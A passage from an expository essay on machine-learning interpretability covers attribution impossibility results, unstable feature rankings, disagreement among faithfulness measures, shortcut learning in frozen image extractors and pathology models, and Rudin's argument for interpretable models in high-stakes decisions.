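The theorem concerns the worst case, and attribution might work better on trained networks than on the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For the curves ax^n − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, they calculated that the attribution would have the wrong sign between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. That range holds for baselines that average zero, but not for every baseline their statement allows. With n = 2 and a single baseline at 0.8, the sign is wrong only about 2 per cent of the time, because the curve bends little between the baseline and the input.

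Their experiments used five tabular datasets, including credit approvals, and three datasets of small images. They trained ten networks on each, picked 20 test examples and varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. This showed them whether raising the feature raises the output more than lowering it does, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried to predict both results from the attributions.

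SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all of these tests. Changing the baseline of Integrated Gradients from zero to each feature's minimum generally helped, but a user could not know that in advance. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which use only the model's behavior near the input, did much better than guessing on some of the tables. On the images, every method was about as good as guessing.

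The image results are weaker evidence against feature attribution than they seem, because each feature was a single pixel. People usually use a heat map to see whether a region matters, not to predict the effect of changing one pixel, and the experiments didn't test whether attributions identify the regions that matter. The experiments also didn't include large frozen extractors.

A linear head on a frozen extractor doesn't strictly satisfy the premise about rich models either, since training can only choose 769 numbers. Someone who knew exactly how the extractor responds to every change in the pixels could use that to interpret the scores, but would hardly need them. The example with x₁ also shows that the scores can mislead even when the function bends only once between the baseline and the input, and deep extractors are far from linear.

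### What the theorem leaves standing

If F is linear in the input features, its slope is the same everywhere, and the user can recover it with gradients, Integrated Gradients or SHAP. The theorem is therefore no reason to distrust the attribution scores for a loan model that adds up weighted columns. The same holds for a linear head if we treat the coordinates of h as its inputs, but those coordinates have no names.

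Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient always distinguishes models that are sensitive to a feature from models that aren't. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail at this however small the neighbourhood is. How small it must be for the gradient to work depends on the model, so the guarantee may not cover a large change, such as a loan applicant doubling their savings.

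Baseline methods can still show how the output would change if a feature were set to its baseline value. In the example, setting x₁ to zero would lower the output from 1.5 to 1, a drop equal to x₁'s score of 0.5. Where features interact, as in the lending example, SHAP divides their joint effect between them, so a feature's score no longer equals the effect of replacing that feature alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model for it directly. We can compare F(1.1, 1) with F(1, 1) to see whether raising x₁ to 1.1 would help. We can check whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the output by changing its pixels at random many times and seeing whether the output changes. They calculate that for ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 per cent of the models whose output can move by 1 per cent when the pixels change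 by 5 per cent, without any false alarms. The calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the model's output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

Direct queries can also answer questions that a heat map leaves open. Smoothing away the noise in the highlighted part of the lung while keeping its average brightness would test whether the noise matters. But the experimenter has to think of the right change. Shanklin and colleagues mention a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting one at a time leaves the penalty in place, so only a query that changes both would reveal it. Edited images may also look unlike any the extractor was trained on.

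### When two features carry the same information

Another impossibility result concerns rankings of features by their importance to a model as a whole. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three properties that people might want from a ranking when features are strongly correlated:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model in question gives the first more importance.
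- It is stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up.)

Suppose a breast cancer model can use either the perimeter or the area of cell nuclei, which are almost perfectly correlated. Some training runs will produce a model that relies more on perimeter, and others one that relies more on area. A complete ranking has to place one above the other, say perimeter above area. A stable ranking keeps that order for every run, so it is unfaithful to the runs that rely more on area. The same argument rules out placing area above perimeter. The proof assumes only that both kinds of run occur, and Caraker and colleagues checked it in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

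To see how common this is, they trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. The models were XGBoost ensembles, which combine many small decision trees. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than a tenth of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature mattered more. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 per cent) were unstable. The share was 35 per cent among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent among the rest, partly because datasets with more features have more pairs, and one unstable pair is enough. They suggest that the true overall share is higher, but they give the survey's statistical power as 32 per cent in one place and about 60 per cent in another.

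Highly correlated features can still have a stable ranking. In a set of consumer loans, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and the order never changed. In the breast cancer data, the largest values of perimeter and area had a correlation of 0.98, and two XGBoost models ranked them in opposite orders 48 per cent of the time. Small neural networks were less stable than XGBoost on this data, with 87 per cent of all feature pairs unstable. Sampling error in SHAP explains little of this instability, because recomputing the scores for one fixed network made only 11 per cent of pairs unstable.

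Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the importance scores over at least 25 models and reporting ties where features are interchangeable. For perimeter and area, averages over 25 models still disagreed 30 per cent of the time. The reported disagreement rate for averages over 50 models is zero, but there were only 50 models, so every such average included the same ones. Averaging also describes what models of this kind tend to use, whereas a patient wants to know what the deployed model used.

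### Correlated coordinates in a representation

The coordinates of a representation are often correlated too. If h₁ and h₂ are nearly equal for every patient, a head with weights (0.9, 0.1) and a head with weights (0.1, 0.9) give nearly the same scores but rank the two coordinates in opposite orders. The theorem therefore applies to coordinates as it does to columns if we consider all the heads that fit about equally well.

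Whether retraining produces such reversals depends on the head. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so retraining it on the same vectors gives the same head and the same ranking, and the theorem's assumption fails. The assumption becomes plausible again if we draw a new sample of patients or use a small neural network as the head, since the network can end up with different weights after each run.

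For anonymous coordinates, the instability of the ranking is also a smaller problem than their lack of meaning. Rotating the axes can remove every correlation between coordinates without changing any decision, but the new coordinates would still have no meaning. The instability matters more for heads that use named inputs, such as the scores in a concept bottleneck. "Enlarged heart" and "fluid around the lungs" often occur together, so which one a report ranks higher may depend on the random seed.

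### Does the map depend on the model at all?

A more basic worry is that a heat map may reflect only the image. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check in which they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change. Plain gradients passed the check, but maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed. Those maps looked convincing largely because they traced the edges in the picture.

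The check was influential, but later work weakened the case for using it to choose between methods. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the failures came from the image tasks rather than the methods, and showed that the conclusions could change on simple tasks they designed. In 2023, Binder and colleagues pointed out that randomising the upper layers leaves the strongest signals from the lower layers in place. Those signals probably still contribute most to the randomised network's output, so a correct map should stay partly the same. They also showed that uninformative maps can pass easily. For example, a map of random noise passes if it is drawn afresh each time, because it changes completely after the weights are randomised. Passing the check is therefore very weak evidence for a method, although failing it is still a reason for suspicion.

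### Measures of faithfulness disagree

Researchers have also tried to measure an explanation's faithfulness directly, usually by removing or restoring the features it ranks highest. In the insertion test, they start from a blank or blurred image, restore the original pixels in order of importance, and average the probability of the predicted class over all the steps.

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, showed that a map can do very well on the insertion test for the wrong reason. They searched for the order of pixels that maximised the insertion score, and it scored higher than the attribution methods they compared it with. They then switched off the internal channels that had supported the network's original prediction, until the probability for the intact image fell by at least half. With those channels off, the optimised order still kept about 80 per cent of its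 insertion score. The restored pixels evidently produced the right answer largely by a route that the network hadn't needed for the original image.

Shanklin and colleagues showed that even reasonable measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example model has four features, each present or absent. With all four present the output is 20, and removing one lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The table compares three explanations on three measures. Infidelity is the average squared difference between each feature's score and the effect of removing that feature alone. The other two measures use only an explanation's top two features. Sufficiency is the fall in the output when only those two remain, and comprehensiveness is the fall when those two are removed.

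| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure gives the best score to a different explanation, and infidelity and comprehensiveness rank the three explanations in opposite orders. The top explanation gives the exact effect of removing each feature on its own, but an explanation based on single removals can't show what happens when features are removed together. The third and fourth features can substitute for each other, so removing either one does little, while removing both lowers the output by 19.

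This is a constructed case, so it doesn't show how often real explanations swap ranks. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures estimate different quantities, because calling an explanation "faithful" doesn't specify what it is supposed to show about the model. A list of important features might mean that the output depends on them, or that they would be enough to produce it. A hospital that wants to know whether a scanner's marker influences a diagnosis needs a measure that removes the marker, and a high sufficiency score would not answer that question.

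## Shortcuts that a classifier inherits from its extractor

A shortcut is a characteristic that predicts the label in the available data but not under the conditions that matter. For example, if the sickest patients all go to one hospital, a classifier can do well by recognising the marker of that hospital's scanner, and then fail elsewhere. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was watching its questioner's posture.

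A classifier learns shortcuts from its own training data, but the extractor influences which ones it finds because it determines which characteristics are easy to use.

### How an extractor prepares a shortcut

Let d be 1 for a sick patient and −1 for a healthy one, and let s be 1 for hospital A and −1 for hospital B, which supply equal numbers of patients. In the training data, 80 per cent of A's patients are sick and 20 per cent of B's. Take two extractors:

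h = (s, 10d) and h = (10s, d)

A linear probe could read both characteristics from either vector without error. Now train the same head on each, a linear regression that predicts d, with a penalty of 2 times the sum of the squared weights. (Engineers often use strong penalties when labels are scarce.) The heads output

0.98d + 0.004s and 0.24d + 0.44s

The hospital has almost no effect on the score from the head on the first extractor. On the second, the hospital alone determines the sign of the score, so the head misses every sick patient at B and raises a false alarm for every healthy patient at A. It is right for 80 per cent of the training patients, but would be right for only 50 per cent if the disease were equally common at both hospitals. The difference arises from the penalty, because a coordinate that is ten times smaller needs a weight ten times larger to have the same effect, and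 that makes the penalty on the weight a hundred times larger.

Whether a head uses the hospital signal s also depends on its training labels. If the disease had been equally common at both hospitals in the training data, neither head would have used s. But engineers build many heads on one extractor, and a disease is rarely equally common at every hospital in a dataset. Heads for pneumonia, tuberculosis and heart failure could therefore all rely on the hospital, each with its own pattern of errors.

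### Printed text, logos and people

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts in widely used extractors. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of the paper in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

One of their tests imitated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few scans of infected patients were available. They combined 2,597 X-rays without COVID-19, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had collected between 1992 and 2015, with 535 from a public GitHub collection, 342 of them positive. They then trained a head on vectors from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on captioned radiology images.

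The head had a balanced accuracy of 88.6 per cent on the test set. It classified every NIH scan correctly, but on the GitHub scans alone it scored 75.2 per cent and misclassified 40 per cent of the negative ones as COVID-19.

The test set had only 140 scans, 70 positive and 70 negative. Only 25 of the negatives came from GitHub, so the 40 per cent represents ten scans, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 59 per cent. Still, there were no errors among the 45 NIH negatives, and that difference is too large to be chance. The overall score is also less impressive than it looks, because every positive scan came from GitHub. Labelling every GitHub scan positive and every NIH scan negative would have scored 82 per cent without using any information about the lungs.

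Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, which divides the similarity between two vectors among pairs of image regions, to see what the vectors of COVID-positive scans had in common. In the pairs they show, the similarity came from text printed on both scans. They could find this without knowing where the scans came from. They infer that the head also relied on the text, which would explain why it struggled to tell positive from negative scans within the GitHub collection. The inference is plausible, but BiLRP explains only why two vectors are similar and doesn't show why the head gave a particular score.

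They tested reliance more directly by training linear heads to distinguish eight kinds of truck in ImageNet photographs, using vectors from CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, a method related to SimCLR. For two pictures of garbage trucks, the similarity between CLIP's vectors came from a logo in the corner, while the similarity in the other two models came from the trucks. The researchers then inserted a logo into every test picture, so that its presence no longer indicated the kind of truck. The table gives accuracy in per cent for this test and a similar one on 16 kinds of fish.

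| Extractor | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| CLIP, text-sensitive parts removed | 85.2 | 85.0 | not reported | not reported |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained on labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo lowered the CLIP head's accuracy by 4.5 points and the others' by at most 0.6. Only the logo had changed, so the CLIP head must have relied on it. The researchers then removed the channels in an early layer of CLIP that responded most strongly to text, and accuracy on the pictures with logos rose to 85.0 per cent.

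The fish results are harder to interpret. BiLRP suggested that all three extractors matched pictures by the people in them and made little use of the fish, so Kauffmann and colleagues tested the heads only on pictures with people, after balancing the kinds of fish. Every head did worse, including the one on the label-trained network, which lost 2.0 points, so pictures with people may be harder to classify. Barlow Twins' loss of 7.5 points is hard to explain by that alone, but the evidence against SimCLR and CLIP is weak because they lost only 3.6 and 2.7 points.

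They attribute these shortcuts more to the training methods than to the data. A person in the middle of a picture often appears in both crops that SimCLR and Barlow Twins have to match, and printed words and faces help CLIP match pictures with captions. The methods probably matter, since the extractors responded differently to the same pictures. But CLIP also learned from different data than the other two, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

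The study found a similar weakness in factory inspection, where a system learns from pictures of flawless products and flags anything unusual. One simple detector compares each new picture, pixel by pixel, with the most similar training pictures. It averaged an F1 of 0.92 across five kinds of product, where F1 combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. An attribution analysis showed that the detector's scores came partly from fine-grained noise in the background.

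Kauffmann and colleagues then switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths out such noise. This lowered the anomaly scores of all products, including defective ones, so the detector missed 26 per cent of defects instead of 4, and its F1 fell to 0.80. The F1 of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector built on a pretrained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. When every picture was blurred beforehand, both detectors reached an F1 of at least 0.93 with either shrinking method.

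### Hospital signatures in tissue images

Laboratories slice, stain and scan biopsy tissue before a pathologist examines it on a screen. They do this in slightly different ways, which leaves a signature in the images that is unrelated to the disease.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly this signature shapes the vectors of ten extractors. They used 2,000 small images of five cancer types from five medical centres. For each image i, they found the k = 50 images with the most similar vectors and computed

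R = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ)

Here j runs over the neighbours of i, y is the cancer type, c is the centre, and 1(…) is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The robustness index is the number of neighbours with the same cancer divided by the number from the same centre.

Virchow2 was the only extractor to score above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and logistic regression on its vectors identified the centre 99.3 per cent of the time but the cancer type only 83 per cent.

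De Jong and colleagues also linked the signature to classification errors. They used a head that classifies an image by a vote among its nearest neighbours, so they could see which training images had caused each mistake. All five centres had supplied images of breast and colon cancer, so if the centre made no difference, a fifth of the neighbours that voted for the wrong cancer should have come from the same centre as the misclassified image. The share was higher for every extractor, and it was over 95 per cent among Phikon-v2's closest neighbours.

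The index has a flaw, because neighbours that share both the cancer and the centre count on both sides of the fraction. A newer version leaves them out:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same biology from other centres, and OS is the number with other biology from the same centre. Suppose an image has 50 neighbours, of which 30 share both its cancer and its centre, 5 share only the cancer and 15 share only the centre. The old index is 35/45 = 0.78, which suggests that biology and centre have a fairly equal influence. The new one is 5/20 = 0.25, which shows that the centre dominates. The new index runs from 0 to 1, so Virchow2's 1.2 on the old index can't be compared with the scores below.

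Kömen and colleagues used the new index in PathoROB, a benchmark they published in Nature Communications in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, the benchmark covers about 100,000 images from 34 medical centres. All 20 extractors they tested had robustness problems, and the centre an image came from could be identified from their vectors with 88 to 98 per cent accuracy. In one case, a classifier that had learned to associate a hospital with healthy tissue classified a clearly malignant image as normal with high confidence. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) quotes robustness scores of 0.463 to 0.877 from an earlier version of the PathoROB study.

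The new index can't score every image. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that in Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node images, only 10 to 46 per cent of images had any neighbours that counted, depending on the extractor. They propose a margin that exists for every image:

(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

where d_SO and d_OS are the average distances to the five nearest images of each kind. It is positive if images with the same biology from other centres are closer. The median on Camelyon ranged from −0.44 to 0.20 across 20 extractors. Even the extractor with the fewest problem images had a margin of zero or less for 9 per cent of them.

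Grisi and colleagues also tested whether such vectors cause heads to rely on shortcuts. They trained linear heads on datasets in which the centre and the diagnosis ranged from unrelated to perfectly matched. As the match became closer, heads on extractors with a high median margin lost less performance than heads on the others. The rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.93 in three image collections, and between 0.64 and 0.85 when the test images came from unseen sources. This is good evidence that shortcuts come partly from the extractor, because the training data and the type of head were the same for every extractor. On test images from familiar centres, the robustness index predicted the losses about as well as the margin did.

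On Camelyon, the median margin tended to be lower when a nearest-neighbour probe could identify the centre more accurately (rank correlation −0.94). This is compatible with the earlier finding that readability is a poor guide to reliance, because a nearest-neighbour probe depends on the directions in which vectors differ most. In the two-hospital example, such a probe would respond to the difference between s and 10s, while a linear probe reads both perfectly.

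### Failure without a shortcut

A head can also fail on a new scanner without having learned a shortcut. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) trained linear heads to recognise five kinds of white blood cell from the vectors of 15 frozen extractors. All the training images came from one collection made with one type of scanner, so the scanner couldn't help predict the kind of cell.

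On other images from the same collection, the heads had F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.997, averaged over the five kinds. On three collections from other sources, the scores were 34 to 72 per cent lower. DinoBloom-L, an extractor for blood cells, ranked first on the original collection but tenth on the one that differed most, even though its training had included images from that collection. It scored 0.552 there, while the best extractor scored 0.704.

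The heads also remained confident when they were wrong. Their calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.004 to 0.35. Rescaling the confidences using the original collection reduced the error only to 0.32. Rescaling them using labels from the new collection reduced it to 0.07, but a laboratory that has just installed a scanner may not have such labels.

A new scanner may shift every vector in the same way. If a head is trained on data from a single scanner, this shift is absent from its training data, so the head isn't trained to ignore it. Sharma and Tapadiva found that the main measurable change between collections was a shift in the coordinates' averages. The collections came from different laboratories, though, so the scanner may not be the only cause.

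One repair that needs no labels is to standardise the new vectors using their own averages and spreads, but this lowered F1 by 0.07 to 0.08 with realistic mixtures of cells. The averages also depend on the mix, and most white blood cells in a typical sample are neutrophils. Sharma and Tapadiva instead used the head's predictions to sort the cells by type, and gave each type equal weight in the averages. This raised F1 in all 18 scenarios, by 0.059 on average, although a few extractors did worse in some of them, and the calibration error was still 0.29.

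### Testing what a classifier relies on

Comparing error rates between subgroups is the easiest test, since it needs only predictions, correct labels and a record of each case's subgroup. It exposed the false alarms on GitHub's X-rays. It can't be used to compare sources if nobody recorded them, and error rates for small subgroups are uncertain. Unequal error rates may also have other causes, such as the make-up of the test set, as the dispute over race in chest X-rays showed. Equal error rates don't rule out a shortcut, because it may work in every subgroup. For example, if every hospital prints a note on the scans of its sickest patients, a classifier that relies on the notes will look equally accurate at every hospital.

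Data from a new site can reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected, but someone has to label that data. A drop in accuracy doesn't show what caused it, and accuracy may not drop at all if the new site follows the same practices as the old one.

A high robustness index does not make this test unnecessary. Ebbert and Della Corte classified prostate tissue as benign or as one of the growth patterns that pathologists use to grade cancer. With seven extractors, accuracy was 20 to 27 percentage points lower on slides absent from training than on new parts of the same slides. Virchow2, which had the best index in the study of ten extractors, tied for the lowest accuracy on unseen slides, at 47.2 per cent. HistoEncoder, trained on prostate tissue, had the highest, at 59.7 per cent, even though its vectors were also the most accurate for identifying the slide. The benchmark has only nine slides, all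 from one institution, so it tests generalisation to new patients but not to new hospitals.

The most direct way to test what a classifier relies on is to edit its input, as with the trucks with added logos. In pathology, a laboratory can scan the same slide on two machines to see whether the scanner matters. Changing the stain is harder, because the laboratory usually has to stain a neighbouring slice, which doesn't contain exactly the same cells. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues instead simulate measured differences in the standard tissue stain (*A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, 2026).

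Testing a classifier on edited inputs finds only the problems that someone thought to simulate. In the blood-cell study, DinoBloom was insensitive to artificial changes in stain, but the classifiers built on it still failed on real images from elsewhere. An edit can also change more than intended. For example, a logo pasted onto a photo of a truck may cover part of the truck. A hospital would do well to check suspected shortcuts with edited inputs and to look for others by testing on new data.

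### Repairing the head

A head can often learn to ignore a shortcut if the shortcut no longer predicts the label in its training data. In the two-hospital example, if we balance the data so that half the patients at each hospital are sick, the head on h = (10s, d) outputs 0.33d, which has the right sign for every patient, even though the extractor has not changed.

In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson took image classifiers that had learned to rely on backgrounds and retrained only the last layer, using a small dataset in which each kind of background appeared equally often with each label. This worked about as well as methods that retrained the whole network. The networks had therefore learned the right features alongside the shortcuts, but the original last layer had weighted them badly.

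The pathology extractors look suitable for this repair, because a nearest-neighbour probe on Camelyon distinguished tumour from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.93 for all 20. But balancing requires engineers to know the shortcut, record it for every training case and have examples of every combination of shortcut and label. The COVID-19 data contained no positive scans from the NIH, which reweighting cannot supply. Training on the GitHub scans alone would remove the difference between sources, but it would leave only 168 negative training scans, and the text might still predict the diagnosis within the GitHub set.

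Adding varied examples can help even when the training data isn't fully balanced. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found encouraging robustness in several extractors, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

The type of head also matters. In *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025) used slides from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. A head that learned which parts of a slide to weight was on average about 12 points more accurate than one that compared each slide with the average vector of each tumour type. It also depended somewhat less on how strongly the extractor separated the hospitals, but with only eight extractors, this difference could easily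 be chance.

None of these repairs can help if the extractor has dropped the characteristic that the head needs.

### Repairing the extractor

Kauffmann and colleagues argue for repairing the extractor, because otherwise engineers have to remove the same shortcut for every new task. Their repairs were simple, but they tested them on few tasks. Removing CLIP's text-sensitive channels might harm a classifier that needs to read documents, and blurring could hide a hairline crack.

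Further training is a less drastic option. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten pathology extractors with the same method and raised their average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. Most scores on three sets of other tasks improved slightly. Phikon-v2's vectors had clustered by medical centre, but after fine-tuning they clustered by whether cancer was present, even for centres absent from the additional training. However, the older Phikon's robustness index rose only from 0.48 to 0.63.

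The company behind that study, Waiv, released two of the repaired extractors but had not described how it repaired them by September 2026, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026). That paper presents an open alternative, SPECTRA, which uses slides of 46 kinds of tissue, prepared with 13 versions of the stain and scanned on seven machines. At each step, the extractor receives 900 spots of tissue under two combinations of stain and scanner, and learns to match each spot with its counterpart. All 900 candidates share the same stain and scanner, so the extractor can't use either to find the match. As in SimCLR, the training discourages the extractor from encoding whatever differs between the two views.

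| Extractor | Index before | After, Filiot and colleagues | After, SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80 to 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

SPECTRA's scores are probably slightly optimistic, because its developers used the same benchmark to choose which version of each extractor to keep. But the extractors also improved in a separate test with stains and scanners held back from training. When the scanner changed, they found the matching spot among 256 candidates at least 99 per cent of the time, compared with 75–98 per cent before. When the stain changed, they found it 88–93 per cent of the time, compared with 56–83 per cent before. Calibration got worse for several extractors, though.

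In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to an extractor on strongly altered images and likewise found fewer signs of dataset-specific information afterward.

A higher index means that biology has more influence on which vectors are close together. Balanced data is still needed after the extractor is repaired, because a head trained on badly unbalanced data might use what remains of the hospital's signature. For a hospital with one classifier and a known shortcut, retraining the head takes less work than repairing the extractor and is easier to check. Repairing the extractor makes more sense when many heads share it, or when the data for each task is too scarce to balance. But the repair changes the vectors, so engineers have to retrain and retest every existing head, including those that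 worked well.

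## Comprehensibility in high-stakes decisions

An engineer who suspects that a classifier relies on a shortcut can test it on thousands of edited inputs. But a doctor with one patient's score, or a person who has been refused a loan, usually has only the explanation that came with the decision. Whether that explanation is good enough depends on what they want to do with it.

### Four uses for an explanation

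A radiologist deciding whether to overrule a classifier's pneumonia score needs to know what the classifier relied on in that particular X-ray. The explanation has to be available before treatment starts, in terms the radiologist can check against the image. Knowing that the classifier relies on scanner markers in 3 per cent of cases would not show whether this X-ray is one of them.

An applicant who is refused a loan may want to contest the decision or apply again next year. To contest it, they need to know which facts the lender used and which of them, if wrong, would have changed the outcome. To get a loan next year, they need to know which changes within their power would be enough. For example, the lender may have refused them because of a short credit history, which they can lengthen only by waiting.

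An auditor looking for discrimination works with thousands of decisions, and can compare approval rates and errors between groups without knowing what the model relies on. The auditor does need to know this to show that the model would treat an applicant differently if only their sex were different, and has to test for it by editing inputs. But nobody outside the audit needs to be able to follow the model.

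After a harmful decision, an investigator may want to know who was responsible. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If the people who enter them get 1 per cent wrong, and the mistakes are independent, 73 per cent of defendants will have at least one mistake. To find out whether a mistake changed a particular score, the investigator has to correct the entry and rerun the same version of the model. That requires good records and access to the model, but the model doesn't have to be simple.

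### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin, a computer scientist, wants people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. By this she means models whose form is restricted so that people can follow them, such as a short list of rules. The argument has five premises:

1. An explanation made after the fact cannot match the black box everywhere. If it did, it could replace the black box.
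2. Users can't tell where the explanation fails. If it is right for 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong for one in ten, and nobody knows which.
3. Even an accurate explanation may leave out too much. In one example, the heat map for why a picture shows a husky looks almost the same as the map for why it shows a flute.
4. In medicine, credit and criminal justice, errors that go unnoticed for these reasons do serious harm.
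5. An interpretable model with about the same accuracy usually exists.

Rudin suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

The opening premise holds for explanations that are simplified models. Rudin's example is an analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a formula that included race to the scores. COMPAS may not use race, but race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the formula could predict the scores well and still misrepresent how COMPAS computes them. Concluding from the formula that COMPAS uses race is the same mistake as concluding from a probe that a classifier relies on a feature.

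Some explanations, however, don't imitate the model. A statement such as "With $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified" can be exactly true of a black box. Rudin replies that the smallest sufficient change differs from person to person, and that such a statement doesn't show how to weigh information the model never received. Both points are fair, but they show that the explanation is incomplete rather than false. It may still be enough for an applicant who only wants to know how to qualify.

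### Are interpretable models as accurate?

The premise about accuracy matters most, because without it Rudin's proposal would mean accepting worse predictions. The best evidence for it comes from tables with meaningful columns. One interpretable model predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. On data from one Florida county, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, interpretable models did as well as the black boxes. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions.

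Rudin also gives a general reason to expect this. A finite dataset often allows many different models that are almost equally accurate. If this set of models, called the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one.

That is plausible for rearrest or loan default, where much of the outcome depends on unrecorded factors, so many models reach the same limit on accuracy. The argument is weaker where some models are far more accurate than others, as deep networks are on images. A short formula in pixels would also explain nothing, because individual pixels have no meaning of their own.

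For images, Rudin therefore points to prototype networks. These compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a sparrow, and base the decision on a weighted sum of the similarities. So far they have been about as accurate as the networks they were built from. But the similarities come from a learned representation, and a person who sees two matching patches still has to guess why they match. In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a prototype network's matches could depend on JPEG compression, which people barely notice. A match based on the stains in two tissue images could mislead a pathologist in the same way.

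The evidence from medical extractors is less favourable. Wesp and colleagues' anatomy classifiers, for example, did clearly worse when limited to ten dictionary directions. Speech is at least as hard, because one second of telephone sound is 8,000 numbers, and familiar measures of it, such as pitch and loudness, leave out most of what distinguishes one word from another.

### Language models built to be interpretable

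The company Guide Labs has tried to build interpretability into a language model from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the result, Steerling-8B. The researchers compiled more than 33,000 concepts and used them to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. They inserted a concept bottleneck between the main network and the layer that chooses words, so that each candidate word's score is an exact sum of contributions from the named concepts and from a remainder those concepts don't cover. Users can turn a concept up or down and see how the output changes.

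The model can also attribute an output to words in the input. Its training hides words at random, so a hidden word makes a natural baseline. This avoids a common objection to attribution by deletion, that the edited input is unlike anything in training.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the bottleneck over a thousandfold range of computing power to measure its effect on performance. The models with the bottleneck were slightly worse, but the gap did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and routed more of each prediction through them. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of open models trained with roughly two to 16 times as much computing power. The controlled runs are better evidence of the effect of interpretability, because the comparison with open models also reflects the difference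 in computing power.

The results count against the common belief that larger models must give up more to be interpretable. However, the exact sum starts only at the concepts. The billions of parameters that compute those concepts from the text are no easier to follow than those in any other language model. The 33,000 concept values also leave plenty of room for leakage. Steerling-8B offers much less than Rudin's short rule lists, which let a defendant check the whole calculation.

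### The argument for validated performance

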